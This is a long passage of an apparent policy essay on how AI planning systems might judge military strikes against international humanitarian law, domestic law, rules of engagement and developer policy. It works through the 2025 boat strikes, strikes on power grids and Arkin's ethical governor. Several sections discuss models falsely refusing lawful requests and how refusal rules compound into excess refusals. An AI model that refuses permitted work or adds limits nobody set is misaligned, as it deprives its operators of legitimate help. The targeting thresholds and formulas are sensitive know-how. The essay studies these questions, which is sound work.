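The court allowed targeted killing only under certain conditions. It required well-founded information about the person's identity and activities, and it prohibited killing anyone whom soldiers could arrest without excessive risk. Harm to bystanders had to be proportionate, and an independent investigation had to follow. A machine could check whether a file on the target exists, but judging whether an arrest is feasible would require more information, such as how well guarded the house is and which units are nearby.

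The US *Law of War Manual* does not accept significant parts of the ICRC's guidance as customary law. It allows attacks on people who belong to a hostile armed group, formally or in practice, without requiring that each have a combat function. A member who keeps the group's accounts could be a target under the Manual but could be a protected civilian under the ICRC's guidance.

Suppose the conflict with the cartels is real and a man pilots a cocaine boat for one of them for a fee. Under the ICRC's guidance and the 2006 judgment, he is probably a civilian, because he helps the group earn money but takes no part in fighting. OLC goes further in its published opinion on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, saying that civilians may participate directly "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects this claim, and earlier US practice gives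 it little support. In 2015, American aircraft attacked tanker trucks carrying oil that financed Islamic State, but first dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run. The United States considered the oil a lawful target but did not treat the drivers as targets merely because they transported it.

If only the cocaine is a lawful target, the crew's deaths count as civilian harm, and the machine must weigh nine or 11 lives against the military advantage of destroying one cargo.

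The facts are uncertain too. The US Coast Guard found no drugs on 21 percent of the vessels it stopped off Venezuela between September 2024 and early October 2025, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. Suppose 79 percent of flagged boats carry drugs and 90 percent of those (an invented figure) work for a listed group. Only about 71 percent of the boats would then fit the government's theory. Military intelligence may select boats more accurately than the Coast Guard did, and Southern Command, which runs the campaign, regularly says intelligence confirmed its targets. But according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*, Senator Tim Kaine says nobody in congressional briefings has listed drugs on board among the targeting criteria. A machine that follows the briefed criteria might therefore never check whether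 a boat is carrying drugs.

### If there is no armed conflict

Human rights law then applies to the killing, if it binds the attacking state in the place where the strike happens. The United States has long held that the main human rights treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not bind it outside its territory. The UN committee that monitors the treaty disagrees. American murder statutes and the customary ban on arbitrary killing do not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

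Critics of the boat strikes apply the usual peacetime rule. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes* argues that the government must first try non-lethal measures such as arrest, and may kill only as a last resort against a concrete, specific and imminent threat of death or serious injury. The US government has used a looser idea of imminence when claiming self-defence. In a 2011 white paper on killing al-Qaeda leaders who were US citizens, the Justice Department wrote that an imminent threat does not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. It reasoned that such leaders plan attacks continually and that the government may get only one chance to stop them.

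That reasoning has some force against a man who plans bombings, but it hardly applies to a boat carrying cocaine. Any deaths would come weeks later, after a series of sales and the buyers' choice to take the drug. Bertrand notes that the Coast Guard has continued to seize drugs in the eastern Pacific without lethal force, so arrest is evidently possible at least some of the time. A machine could detect whether a gun is pointed at a patrol ship and calculate how soon a cutter could reach the boat. Those facts would be enough for it to refuse most such strikes under the peacetime rule, once someone had told it that the rule applies.

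### Entering another state

The UN Charter forbids force against another state's territory. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* lists the recognised grounds on which a state may use it: authorisation by the Security Council, the territorial state's consent, and self-defence. The United States, Israel and several other governments also claim a right to act in self-defence against a group in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Other governments have rejected this doctrine or never endorsed it, partly because the attacker usually decides for itself whether the other state is unable.

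The boat of 2 September was in international waters, so the strike did not involve entering another state's territory. That issue arose later, when the CIA reportedly struck a docking area in Venezuela and US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. In its unclassified opinion on the capture, OLC reached no definitive conclusion on how international law applied, because international law "does not restrict the president as a matter of domestic law" in such operations. *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn’t constrained by US or international law* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026) traces this position to a 1989 OLC opinion. A machine that took "lawful" to mean lawful under domestic law, as OLC reads it, would not consider whether international law permitted entry into another state's territory.

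| Question | What a machine could find out | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an armed conflict? | Dates and casualties of attacks, signs of a command structure | Whether a conflict exists, and with whom |
| Does it extend here? | The coordinates | Whether the conflict follows a group's members |
| What is the person's status? | What he carries and does on video, earlier reports | The meaning of direct participation, secret intelligence |
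| Is the threat imminent? | Weapons in use, the distance to the nearest patrol ship | Which law applies, and how soon counts as imminent |
| Is entry lawful? | The border, a ship's flag | Consent, a UN resolution or a claim of self-defence |

Each answer in the last column should be recorded with the date and the name of the person who gave it. The system can then rerun a request with each rival answer and report whether the result changes. If the result changes, the request depends on a contested premise, and the commander should know that before approving the request.

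### The first strike under the four standards

Even under IHL alone, this test gives a different result for the first strike. If a lawyer has told the machine that there is no armed conflict, it has to apply human rights law instead and should refuse. If the lawyer has told it that there is one, the machine still has to decide whether the crew or the cargo is a lawful target. It would refuse under the ICRC's reading of direct participation but might comply under OLC's. A machine that refuses only what is unlawful on every serious reading would have to judge whether the government's reading is serious, and many experts say it is not. The machine should at least refer the decision.

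Under domestic law, a machine that treats OLC opinions as binding would have complied from 5 September. One that reads only statutes would have found that Congress made drug trafficking at sea a crime punishable by imprisonment after a trial, and did not authorise war on the cartels. A 1981 executive order banning assassination also supports refusal, although successive administrations have held that killing a lawful target in war or self-defence is not assassination. The government's best answer to the lack of authorisation from Congress is the president's own constitutional powers, but the courts have left such claims largely undecided.

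Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* argues that OLC's approval frees officers from the dilemma of whether to obey and immunises them. A machine gets neither benefit. It can use the OLC opinion only as a statement of the law, and it can test that statement only if someone gives it the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

The ROE would probably have permitted the first strike. A machine checking Hegseth's order of 5 August would have compared the boat's route and behaviour with the description of a target, and could have complied without knowing who any of the 11 people were.

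Under developer policy, the answer depends on the company and on how the military uses the model. Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped a strike that a human selected and ordered, but would have forbidden Claude to select and fire on boats by itself. OpenAI later agreed to "all lawful purposes", so the answer under its policy depends on whether the strike was lawful, which is disputed. A company could forbid killing suspected criminals without trial, but the D.C. Circuit's September ruling gives it a reason to keep that rule out of the model's training.

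### The strike on the survivors

The follow-up strike came 41 minutes after the first, according to Just Security. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order beforehand to "kill everybody". Officials have since given a different account. *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025) examines that account and concludes that the strike raises serious legal concerns even without such an order. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the follow-up strike, PBS News Hour reported. After Bradley briefed lawmakers, Senator Tom Cotton said the admiral had denied receiving an order to kill everyone.

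Lawmakers who watched the video also disagree about what the two men were doing. Some saw shirtless, unarmed survivors waving their arms, perhaps for help. Cotton said they were trying to turn the boat over and continue. The government says that it aimed the strike at the vessel, which was still afloat with cocaine inside, and that it acted in self-defence and complied with the law of armed conflict.

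The law on the shipwrecked is much clearer than the law on drug boats. Common Article 3 protects anyone out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or any other cause, and the Second Geneva Convention protects shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea. Additional Protocol I withdraws the protection only if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The *Law of War Manual* uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

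The government's strongest argument is that the wreck was still a military target and that the men's deaths were incidental to destroying it. The strike would then be judged under the rules on precautions and proportionality, not as a direct attack on protected people. But this argument holds only if cocaine is a lawful target in a real armed conflict. Even then, the attackers had 41 minutes to consider dropping a raft or sending a ship, and they would have gained little by destroying a disabled boat a few hours sooner. The argument that survivors might drift to safety and resume trafficking would apply to almost anyone in the water, including American sailors.

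A British military court rejected a similar defence in 1945. Heinz-Wilhelm Eck, a German submarine commander, had ordered his crew to fire on the wreckage of the Greek steamer *Peleus* while survivors clung to it. He said he wanted to remove traces that might lead aircraft to his submarine. The court's legal adviser, quoted in The Wire, suggested that the order's illegality must have been obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence". The court convicted Eck and the crew members who had fired, and sentenced Eck to death.

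A machine could refuse the follow-up strike without deciding whether there was an armed conflict, because the answer makes little difference to the strike's legality. Finley, reporting for the Associated Press, cites legal experts who say that killing the survivors would have been a crime in peacetime or in an armed conflict. The machine would need to recognise two people on a disabled wreck and see that they were not attacking anyone, and it would have had 41 minutes of video for this. Many critics regard the first strike as plainly illegal too, but to refuse that one, the machine would have to reject the executive's view that a war exists.

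IHL would therefore give a machine firm grounds to refuse an order to kill the two men. If the order was to destroy the wreck, the machine should at least delay the plan until someone had tried to rescue them.

US domestic law mostly leads to the same result. The War Crimes Act makes it an offence to murder people who are out of the fight, and ordinary murder law applies when there is no conflict. But the act excludes collateral damage, so a machine that accepted the government's description of the target might miss the offence. Even on OLC's own reasoning, its approval of the campaign would not settle whether the killings are lawful. OLC wrote in its opinion on the Maduro operation that lawful authorisation does not make "any and all use of force in its completion lawful", according to The Independent's *US releases legal memo citing justifications for Maduro’s capture*.

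The rules of engagement for the operation are secret. The American standing rules require compliance with the law of armed conflict, so a machine that checked all of them should also refuse. One that checked only Hegseth's order of 5 August might have found that the boat was an authorised target and still afloat, and so approved another missile. If an officer had entered "kill everybody" as a rule, the machine would have had orders to do something the standing rules forbid.

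Later practice shows a safer rule was available. In December 2025, people jumped from two boats before US forces attacked the vessels, and Southern Command asked the Coast Guard to search for them, according to The Independent's *US strikes three more alleged drug boats, leaving three dead*. Southern Command requested a search again in June 2026. A designer could encode that practice as a ban on further strikes while survivors are in the water, unless they commit a hostile act.

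Developer policy is the least certain of the four standards. Neither of Anthropic's limits mentions survivors, and OpenAI's contract relies on the word "lawful". The model's training might still produce a refusal. Futurism's *Strike One* describes a screenshot in which somebody gave the Pentagon's GenAI.mil chatbot a hypothetical matching the reported events. The chatbot replied that the order to kill the survivors was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it.

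That is one unverified exchange, and the question included the missile's purpose, "to blow up the survivors". It was also a request for a legal opinion, so the answer does not show that the model would decline to plan the strike. A better test would present the order as officials later described it, as a request to destroy a floating wreck, and see whether the model notices the two men in the video without being told.

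## Dual-use objects under the four standards

Objects can be as hard to classify as people, because one power station can supply both an army headquarters and a maternity ward. Soldiers and lawyers call these dual-use objects, but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) points out that the law of armed conflict does not recognise the term. In law, an object is either a military objective, which forces may attack, or a civilian object, which they may not. The rules on proportionality and precautions cover the civilians who also depend on a military objective.

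### The two-part test on four objects

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for objects to count as military objectives. They must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action", where "purpose" means intended future use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising them must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepted the same definition in a 1996 agreement on landmines.

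Almost any military use meets the contribution test. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* adds that an object that meets this test will usually meet the advantage test too, even if civilians use it far more than soldiers do. The exceptions depend on facts that change quickly, and a planning system would have to look for them.

Suppose the drone team's operator asks for a strike on the town's bridge. If enemy supply trucks cross it every night, the bridge contributes to military action. Destroying it offers a definite advantage if the trucks have to make a long detour, but perhaps very little if an equally good bridge stands 2 kilometres upstream. If the enemy has already withdrawn across the river and does not intend to return, the bridge may no longer meet either test.

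A power substation that feeds an air-defence radar contributes to military action while the radar draws power from it. But many military radars have backup generators. If this one has fuel for two days, cutting the power offers little advantage to aircraft flying past the radar tonight. The system would therefore need information about the generator as well as the radar's connection to the substation.

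An oil refinery qualifies as a military objective if it makes diesel for the enemy's tanks and the enemy cannot easily get the fuel elsewhere. The status of a refinery that only sells petrol abroad is disputed.

A commercial data centre qualifies if the enemy army rents servers there to process its drone video. The military advantage of attacking it is harder to establish than for a bridge, because the army may move the software to another site within minutes. The building may also hold a bank's servers and a hospital's patient records. An analyst who knows only that the company has a military contract does not know which building processes the video, or whether any does so today.

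An order that skips these questions is easier to judge. In spring 2026, President Trump suggested that the United States might attack all of Iran's bridges and power plants. CERL's *US commanders would be in ‘untenable position’* reports that Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army lawyer, thought such an order would be illegal. *Trump’s Strait Threat and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) concludes that the law does not put every power plant off limits, but that attackers need proof for each target and may not bomb plants merely to coerce a government. Based on the order's wording alone, a machine could refuse to plan strikes on "all bridges" and offer to assess them one at a time.

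### Objects that only sustain the war economy

The US government holds that an object can be a military objective if it supports the enemy's ability to sustain a war, even if no soldier uses what it produces. The *Law of War Manual* takes this position, and the Military Commissions Act of 2009, which governs trials of certain foreign fighters, defines a military objective by its contribution to "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". American lawyers often cite the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed Confederate cotton because cotton exports paid for weapons. The OLC opinion reportedly uses the same reasoning to treat cocaine as a lawful target.

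The ICRC and most states and scholars who have addressed the question disagree, because they think export revenue is several steps removed from any fighting and the treaty's phrase "military action" is narrower than "war effort". In Just Security's summary of this position, economic importance alone does not make infrastructure a target.

*There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) replies that academic criticism has faded since Ukraine made Russian oil central to its strategy. It cites a Reuters report that Ukrainian drones were a key reason 40 percent of Russia's oil export capacity was halted. This is some evidence of changing attitudes, but it doesn't settle the law. Refineries also make fuel for the Russian army, so many of Ukraine's strikes are lawful on either view. Strikes on export terminals are a better test, but governments that stay silent about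 an ally's strikes have not necessarily accepted the legal theory behind them.

The majority view fits the treaty's wording better. On the American view, any industry that earns enough money could become a target, from wheat to tourism, and only the requirement of a definite advantage would limit the list. But a machine serving US forces cannot simply adopt the majority view, because its users' government rejects it. If an operator asks for a strike on the exporting refinery, the system should first check where the fuel goes, since the answer may make the dispute irrelevant. If the dispute still matters, an American system may plan the strike, while a German one should decline.

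### What to presume in doubt

An attacker often doesn't know whether the enemy is using an object. Article 52(3) of the Protocol covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as homes, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. It is unclear whether a substation belongs in that group, since substations normally serve both civilians and the military.

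Until July 2023 the US *Law of War Manual* rejected any such presumption, warning that it might require unrealistic certainty and encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects. The presumption that replaced this view applies to "persons or objects" (*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual*, 2024), so its wording covers substations and data centres as well as schools.

Despite the presumption, a commander who acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt". The commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the object is a military objective, and mere speculation is not enough, but the manual sets no standard of proof.

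Critics have attacked the manual from opposite directions. In February 2023, two members of Congress complained that it asked for "feasible precautions" instead of "all feasible precautions", and the July update kept that wording. A practitioner writing in Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* objected that doubt almost always exists, so a lawyer must now tell commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty overcomes that presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found that the update created confusion about how to implement it.

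The practitioner's objection is more serious for a machine than for a commander. A machine has no honest belief, so its designers must replace that phrase with a required probability. Suppose that, based on reports, there is a 70 percent chance that a warehouse near the refinery holds artillery shells. A system that requires 60 percent treats the warehouse as a military objective, while one that requires 90 percent treats it as civilian and holds the request. Both designers could claim to follow the manual. The required probability should also vary with the stakes, because the manual lets commanders consider the time available, the danger to their own troops and the risk to civilians if they are wrong.

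### Which civilian harm counts

Even if the substation is a military objective, the strike must satisfy proportionality. Only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count, so the system can ignore the inconvenience of an evening without power, but it would be harder to justify ignoring what happens when water pumps and hospital equipment stop.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bomb on the substation will probably kill two technicians. The outage also affects a hospital where 30 patients depend on powered equipment. There is a 20 percent chance that the backup generator fails and all of them die, which gives 6 expected deaths. The water pumps that supply 60,000 people also stop, and one person in 2,500 dies from unsafe water over the following weeks, which adds 24. The outage therefore causes 30 expected deaths beyond the two at the site.

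Some military lawyers would count only the two technicians. They argue that later deaths depend on choices the attacker does not control, such as how fast the enemy repairs the grid and whether the hospital stored fuel. They also fear that an enemy could protect any military site by connecting it to a hospital.

The ICRC counts all later harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee. More than 80 states, including the United States, have endorsed a non-binding 2022 declaration that commits their forces to take foreseeable indirect effects into account in populated areas. The *Law of War Manual* takes a middle position, excluding remote harm but including deaths that occur soon after an attack because a connected hospital lost power.

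The formula by Kwik and colleagues allows a strike if harm divided by advantage is no higher than a threshold p. Suppose one expected death counts as one unit of harm, the commander values silencing the radar at 10, and p is 0.5.

| Deaths counted | Total | Harm ÷ advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the site | 2 | 0.2 | Plan the strike |
| Also at the hospital | 8 | 0.8 | Refuse |
| Also from unsafe water | 32 | 3.2 | Refuse |

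The narrowest and broadest readings give opposite verdicts whenever the threshold p is at least 0.2 but below 3.2. The law specifies neither p nor the scale. If p were 1, the system would also approve the strike with eight expected deaths. If the commander valued the radar at 100 because it guided missiles against a crowded city, the ratio for all 32 deaths would be 0.32, and even the broadest reading would allow the strike at the original threshold. A refusal message that said only "disproportionate" would not show which reading, threshold and military value the system had used.

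The choice of reading also affects precautions. In 1999, NATO short-circuited Serbian power installations with graphite filaments, without destroying most of the equipment. A short outage might disable the radar long enough for the aircraft to pass while preventing the 24 deaths from unsafe water. A machine that counts only deaths at the site has no basis for choosing the shorter outage.

The best argument for including later effects is that the treaty's test is based on the harm an attacker may expect, and a death from a failed ventilator can be as predictable as one from the blast. This argument weakens as weeks pass and other causes intervene. The hospital deaths should therefore count in any system. The water deaths should count if engineers can support the estimate, and a human should review the estimate when the result depends on it.

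### The same request under domestic law, ROE and developer policy

Domestic law can change whether an object counts as a military objective, even before the expected deaths are weighed. An American system might apply the Military Commissions Act's definition to a refinery that exports fuel, although Congress wrote that definition for trials, not to instruct US forces. Germany has joined the Protocol, so a German system should use the treaty's "military action" wording. Neither country has a statute that determines whether 32 deaths are too many for one radar.

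ROE can supply the missing number or avoid the need for one. US forces keep a no-strike list of protected objects and a restricted target list of lawful targets that they may attack only under stated conditions. An entry for the substation could allow forces to disable it but not destroy it, forbid any strike in winter, or reserve the decision for the force commander. A machine can check each of these conditions. Such restrictions may reflect politics as much as law. After the 1999 war, President Jacques Chirac said that Belgrade's bridges were still standing thanks to France.

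Under the drone team's invented rule, the force commander must approve any attack expected to kill or injure more than five civilians. The team can proceed without him if the system counts two deaths, but needs his approval if it counts eight or 32. The drafters may never have noticed that they left the method of counting open. Approval levels can also fall quickly. The Hill reported that Hegseth had signed a directive in early 2025 easing restraints and executive oversight on American air strikes abroad. After such a change, a machine would send the request to a more junior officer, but the rule on proportionality would stay the same.

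Developer policy offers less guidance. Anthropic's two limits do not cover a substation that a human has selected, and OpenAI's "all lawful purposes" standard leaves the disputes about the law unresolved. However, Anthropic's usage policy for ordinary customers prohibits helping anyone disrupt power grids or water systems, a sensible rule because a member of the public who asks for such a plan is probably a criminal. A model trained on that rule may refuse a soldier's lawful request because it is worded the same way. The developer should test for this false refusal before delivery, but should not remove the refusal altogether, since the model would then also help black out a city for no military reason.

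### How the disputes reach courts

The most detailed judicial treatment of attacks on a power grid concerns Ukraine. In March 2024, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov. In June it issued two more, for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. All four warrants concern missile strikes on power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023.

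According to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the judges who issued the June warrants found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects. For any installations that may have been military objectives, they found that the expected civilian harm would have been "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated advantage. Russia, which is not a member of the court, says that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target and denies targeting civilians, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia’s Shoigu and Gerasimov*.

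If a strike would be unlawful whether or not the object is a military objective, a machine could likewise refuse without deciding the object's status. But the warrants do not establish how to count harm. Their contents are secret, "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and the court cannot try the four men while they stay out of its reach. The judges probably considered more than deaths at the sites, because they stressed the effects on the safety of civilians, including children and the elderly.

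They also found grounds for a crime against humanity, because the strikes formed a campaign against a civilian population under a state policy. A machine that assesses each request separately could miss such a campaign. It could also underestimate the harm from later strikes, because a grid can route power around the first broken substation but perhaps not around the tenth. The system should update its estimate of the outage after every strike.

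The campaign has continued. Ukraine's prosecutor general sent the ICC further material covering July 2025 to February 2026, according to UNN's *Prosecutor General Kravchenko sent materials to the ICC regarding Russian attacks*. He reported that missile attacks on energy sites in that period had killed 11 civilians and injured 68, and that almost every resident of Ukraine had felt the consequences. His figures come from one party to the war, but they show why the reading matters. A system that counted only direct harm would have included those deaths and injuries but left out the up to a million people who were in freezing homes at one stage in January, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Long, Cold Wait For Justice As Russia Strikes Energy Targets*. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that after another attack on 13 October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said at least 600,000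 people had lost power. After five winters of such attacks, any planner can foresee these effects.

An earlier tribunal, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, reached a different result in 2005. It held that Eritrea's Hirgigo power station, which Ethiopia had bombed in May 2000, was a military objective. It reasoned that power stations usually matter enough to a state's wartime communications, transport and industry to qualify, although its president disagreed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the Hirgigo case concerned a single station near a port with a naval base, while the other concerned a campaign across a whole country.

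Many of these disputes will never reach the ICC's judges. According to Just Security, strikes in 2026 hit Iranian bridges, railways and energy sites, and Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets roughly 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Iran, Kuwait and the United States have not joined the ICC, so its judges could normally hear these cases only if the Security Council referred them or the state concerned accepted jurisdiction. The United States also imposed sanctions on the court in October 2026, as Sukhov (2026) reported in *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*. Designers may therefore have to wait decades for judges to settle these questions.

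### Stated readings and rechecks

Before a state uses an AI system to plan strikes on infrastructure, it should therefore record in writing whether war-sustaining objects qualify as military objectives, what probability overcomes the presumption of civilian status, and which later effects count and for how long. Otherwise the model will apply a reading picked up from its training data, and that reading may change from one week to the next. Recording these decisions will matter more as AI systems initiate more actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

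The system also needs to recheck targets after approving them. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. The US manual's examples of feasible precautions include reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives. Boulanin and colleagues ask how far ahead of an attack someone may make the legal assessment, and the answer should depend on the object. An assessment of a bridge might stay valid for a few hours, while one of a data centre could be out of date before the aircraft takes off.

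New information should also trigger a recheck before the interval ends. If the radar leaves its base at noon, the system should suspend every plan that relies on the substation's link to it. The strike on the school in Minab shows what can happen when such information doesn't reach planners. The US government had intelligence that the building had become a school, but defence officials said it never reached the strike's planners, according to Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. A planning system could have caught the error only if somebody had connected it to that intelligence.

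## Combining the standards in one refusal rule

A military that wants its systems to apply more than one of the four standards has to decide what happens when the standards lead to different decisions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, combined international humanitarian law with rules of engagement in what is probably the first detailed design for such a system.

### Arkin's ethical governor

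Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes the conclusion of Arkin's first long report, which calls its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) then presented a prototype that ran in simulation. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out.

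It uses two kinds of rules. Prohibitions come from IHL and the ROE, and any one of them can block an attack. Permissions come only from the mission's ROE, and at least one must apply before the system can fire. In his reports, Arkin calls these permissions "obligations" because he holds that a robot should kill only when its mission requires it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) write in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that "permissibility alone is inadequate". Real ROE usually authorise force without demanding it, so "permission" is a better name.

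In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The check runs as follows:

1. Commanders have authorised lethal force for the mission, and a person has accepted responsibility for it.
2. The perception software classifies the vehicles as enemy and gives a degree of certainty. If this is below the mission's threshold, the aircraft may not attack.
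3. The governor tests every prohibition, such as those on attacking hospitals and on firing outside the mission area.
4. It looks for a permission that applies. Here the ROE say that the aircraft must engage enemy convoys.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and compares that harm with the target's importance.
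6. If the attack passes every test, the governor lets it proceed. Otherwise it blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.

The system may fire only if D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P is true. D means that the identification is certain enough, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is a permission that applies, and P means that the attack is proportionate. If the ROE contain no relevant permission, the bracket of O terms is false and the system never fires. The design therefore uses the Sanremo handbook's default, under which forces have no authority for actions that the rules don't mention.

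In the simulation, the governor rejected a release point at which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The software allowed this because the convoy ranked 2 on a five-point scale of importance. A table in the software sets the permitted collateral damage at none for level 1, "low" for level 2 and "high" for level 5. Arkin and his co-authors call these values hypothetical.

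### What the design took for granted

The prototype shows what a machine could do once it has been given the facts. The report calls accurate target identification a major assumption, and the simulation supplied the governor with statements such as "target is discriminated", so its success is not evidence that a machine could tell fighters from civilians. Human Rights Watch (2012) rejected the assumption, arguing that fully autonomous robots would be unable to meet the standards of IHL.

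The design also assumed that the law was settled enough to write down as logic. Arkin told Robohub that the logic did not have to be deep "because it is so explicit in many cases". One of the governor's rules shows how this assumption can fail. In a second simulation, based on a 2006 news report, enemy fighters gather in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocks the attack under a ban on striking targets near a cultural landmark, which it attributes to the laws of war.

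IHL is less strict than the coded rule. It protects important cultural sites from attack, but fighters in an ordinary cemetery can still be lawful targets if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The rule is closer to a restriction that a commander might sensibly put in the ROE. Under this design, labelling the rule as law makes it much harder to change than a mission rule.

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, criticises Arkin's project partly because legal rules use words whose meaning is hard to fix. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The higher the standard of reasonableness, the more restrictive this rule is, but a rule encoded as a true-or-false condition has to use one reading. In a collection by UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin acknowledged the related problem that abstract rules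 often conflict in specific situations and that it is often unclear how to resolve the conflict.

Finally, the governor treats holding fire as always acceptable. This is mostly right for a weapon. But IHL also imposes duties to act, such as searching for the shipwrecked, so a planning system can contribute to a violation by withholding help.

Arkin's more recent work, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded, keeps the same combination. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues say that an autonomous weapon must comply with both IHL and the ROE. They propose a score in which 0 marks an illegal use and 1 marks minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it. This leaves contested readings to a lawyer, which is better than leaving them to an engineer. Neither version includes limits set by the developer, and both account for domestic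 law only as far as it shapes the ROE.

### Three ways to combine the standards

The simplest way to add the missing standards is to have the system refuse if any of the four standards forbids the request. Nobody has to rank the standards, and one check may catch a violation that another misses. It also produces more false refusals. If each of the four checks wrongly refuses 2 percent of lawful requests and their errors are independent, together they wrongly refuse 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent.

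This approach also fails when somebody has a duty to act. Suppose the drone team sees enemy sailors in the water after a battle and asks the system to send their position to a rescue ship. The ROE forbid radio transmissions for the next hour, so the system refuses and the sailors may drown. The duty to rescue them covers only what is possible, and a commander might decide that breaking radio silence is too dangerous. The system should refer that decision to the commander.

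Grimal and Pollard would make the strictest approach stricter. They want a machine to reject an order that complies with IHL if the order shows human error, and they count revenge and self-preservation among the flaws it should look for. A commander who acts from revenge may well describe the target inaccurately, so the motive is a good reason to check the facts again. Self-preservation is a poor ground for refusal, because a unit under mortar fire that asks for a strike on the mortar wants to survive and is entitled to defend itself.

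Ranking the standards lets higher law override lower rules. IHL might come first, then domestic law, the ROE and developer policy. This partly matches how the standards already relate, since ROE must stay within international and domestic law. Ranking also gives an answer in the case of the sailors because, unless rescue is impossible, the duty to rescue them outranks the order to keep silent.

But a ranking fails if the machine lets a higher standard's permission override a lower standard's prohibition. IHL may permit an attack on a bridge that the ROE forbid attacking because the force needs it next week. A machine that stopped after checking IHL would plan the strike. IHL permits the attack but doesn't require it, so the machine has no reason to ignore the ROE. Ranking should apply only when the rules impose incompatible duties. Even then, states disagree about the order, since many national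 courts place their own constitution above any treaty.

The remaining approach divides the standards by task. Weapon release might need full checks under IHL and the ROE, while analysis of intercepted messages would mainly need them under domestic privacy law. Kwik and colleagues accept that different systems need different legal functions. A decision aid might need only to sort targets and estimate collateral damage, while a smart missile might only test proportionality. Dividing by task avoids pointless refusals, such as a translation tool declining to translate an enemy's threat because it mentions killing.

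The weakness is that one task supplies the facts for the next. Suppose an analysis tool labels a building a command post based on one intercepted call. The light standard for analysis allows this because labeling a building does not itself harm anyone. If the targeting system then treats the label as a verified fact, the strike can pass every later check without anyone having confirmed the target. The analysis tool should therefore attach its evidence and degree of certainty to the label, and the system that plans the strike should do its own verification.

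### Apparent and real conflicts

In many disagreements between the standards, one permits what another forbids, so refusing complies with both. For example, IHL may permit a strike that the ROE forbid, or German law may forbid a minefield that Lithuanian law would allow. In such cases, the machine can refuse without determining which law takes precedence.

Two standards truly conflict when one requires what the other forbids. In October 1942 Hitler ordered German forces to kill captured commandos, even those in uniform, and his orders had the force of law in Germany. But the 1929 Geneva Convention protected prisoners of war. General Anton Dostler cited the order in his defence after German soldiers shot 15 captured Americans in Italy in 1944. A US military commission rejected that defence in 1945 and sentenced him to death. A machine that ranked domestic law first would have had to help with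 the killings.

A narrower reading of the statute can resolve some conflicts of this kind. Suppose a legislature passes a statute ordering the army to "destroy the enemy's power supply". Read literally, the order covers a substation that serves only a hospital, and IHL protects that substation. But the order can also be read to cover only the parts of the grid that qualify as military objectives, so the army can obey both the statute and IHL. US courts have presumed since 1804 that Congress does not intend to violate international law if another reading of the statute is possible. A machine should apply the same presumption and record that it did.

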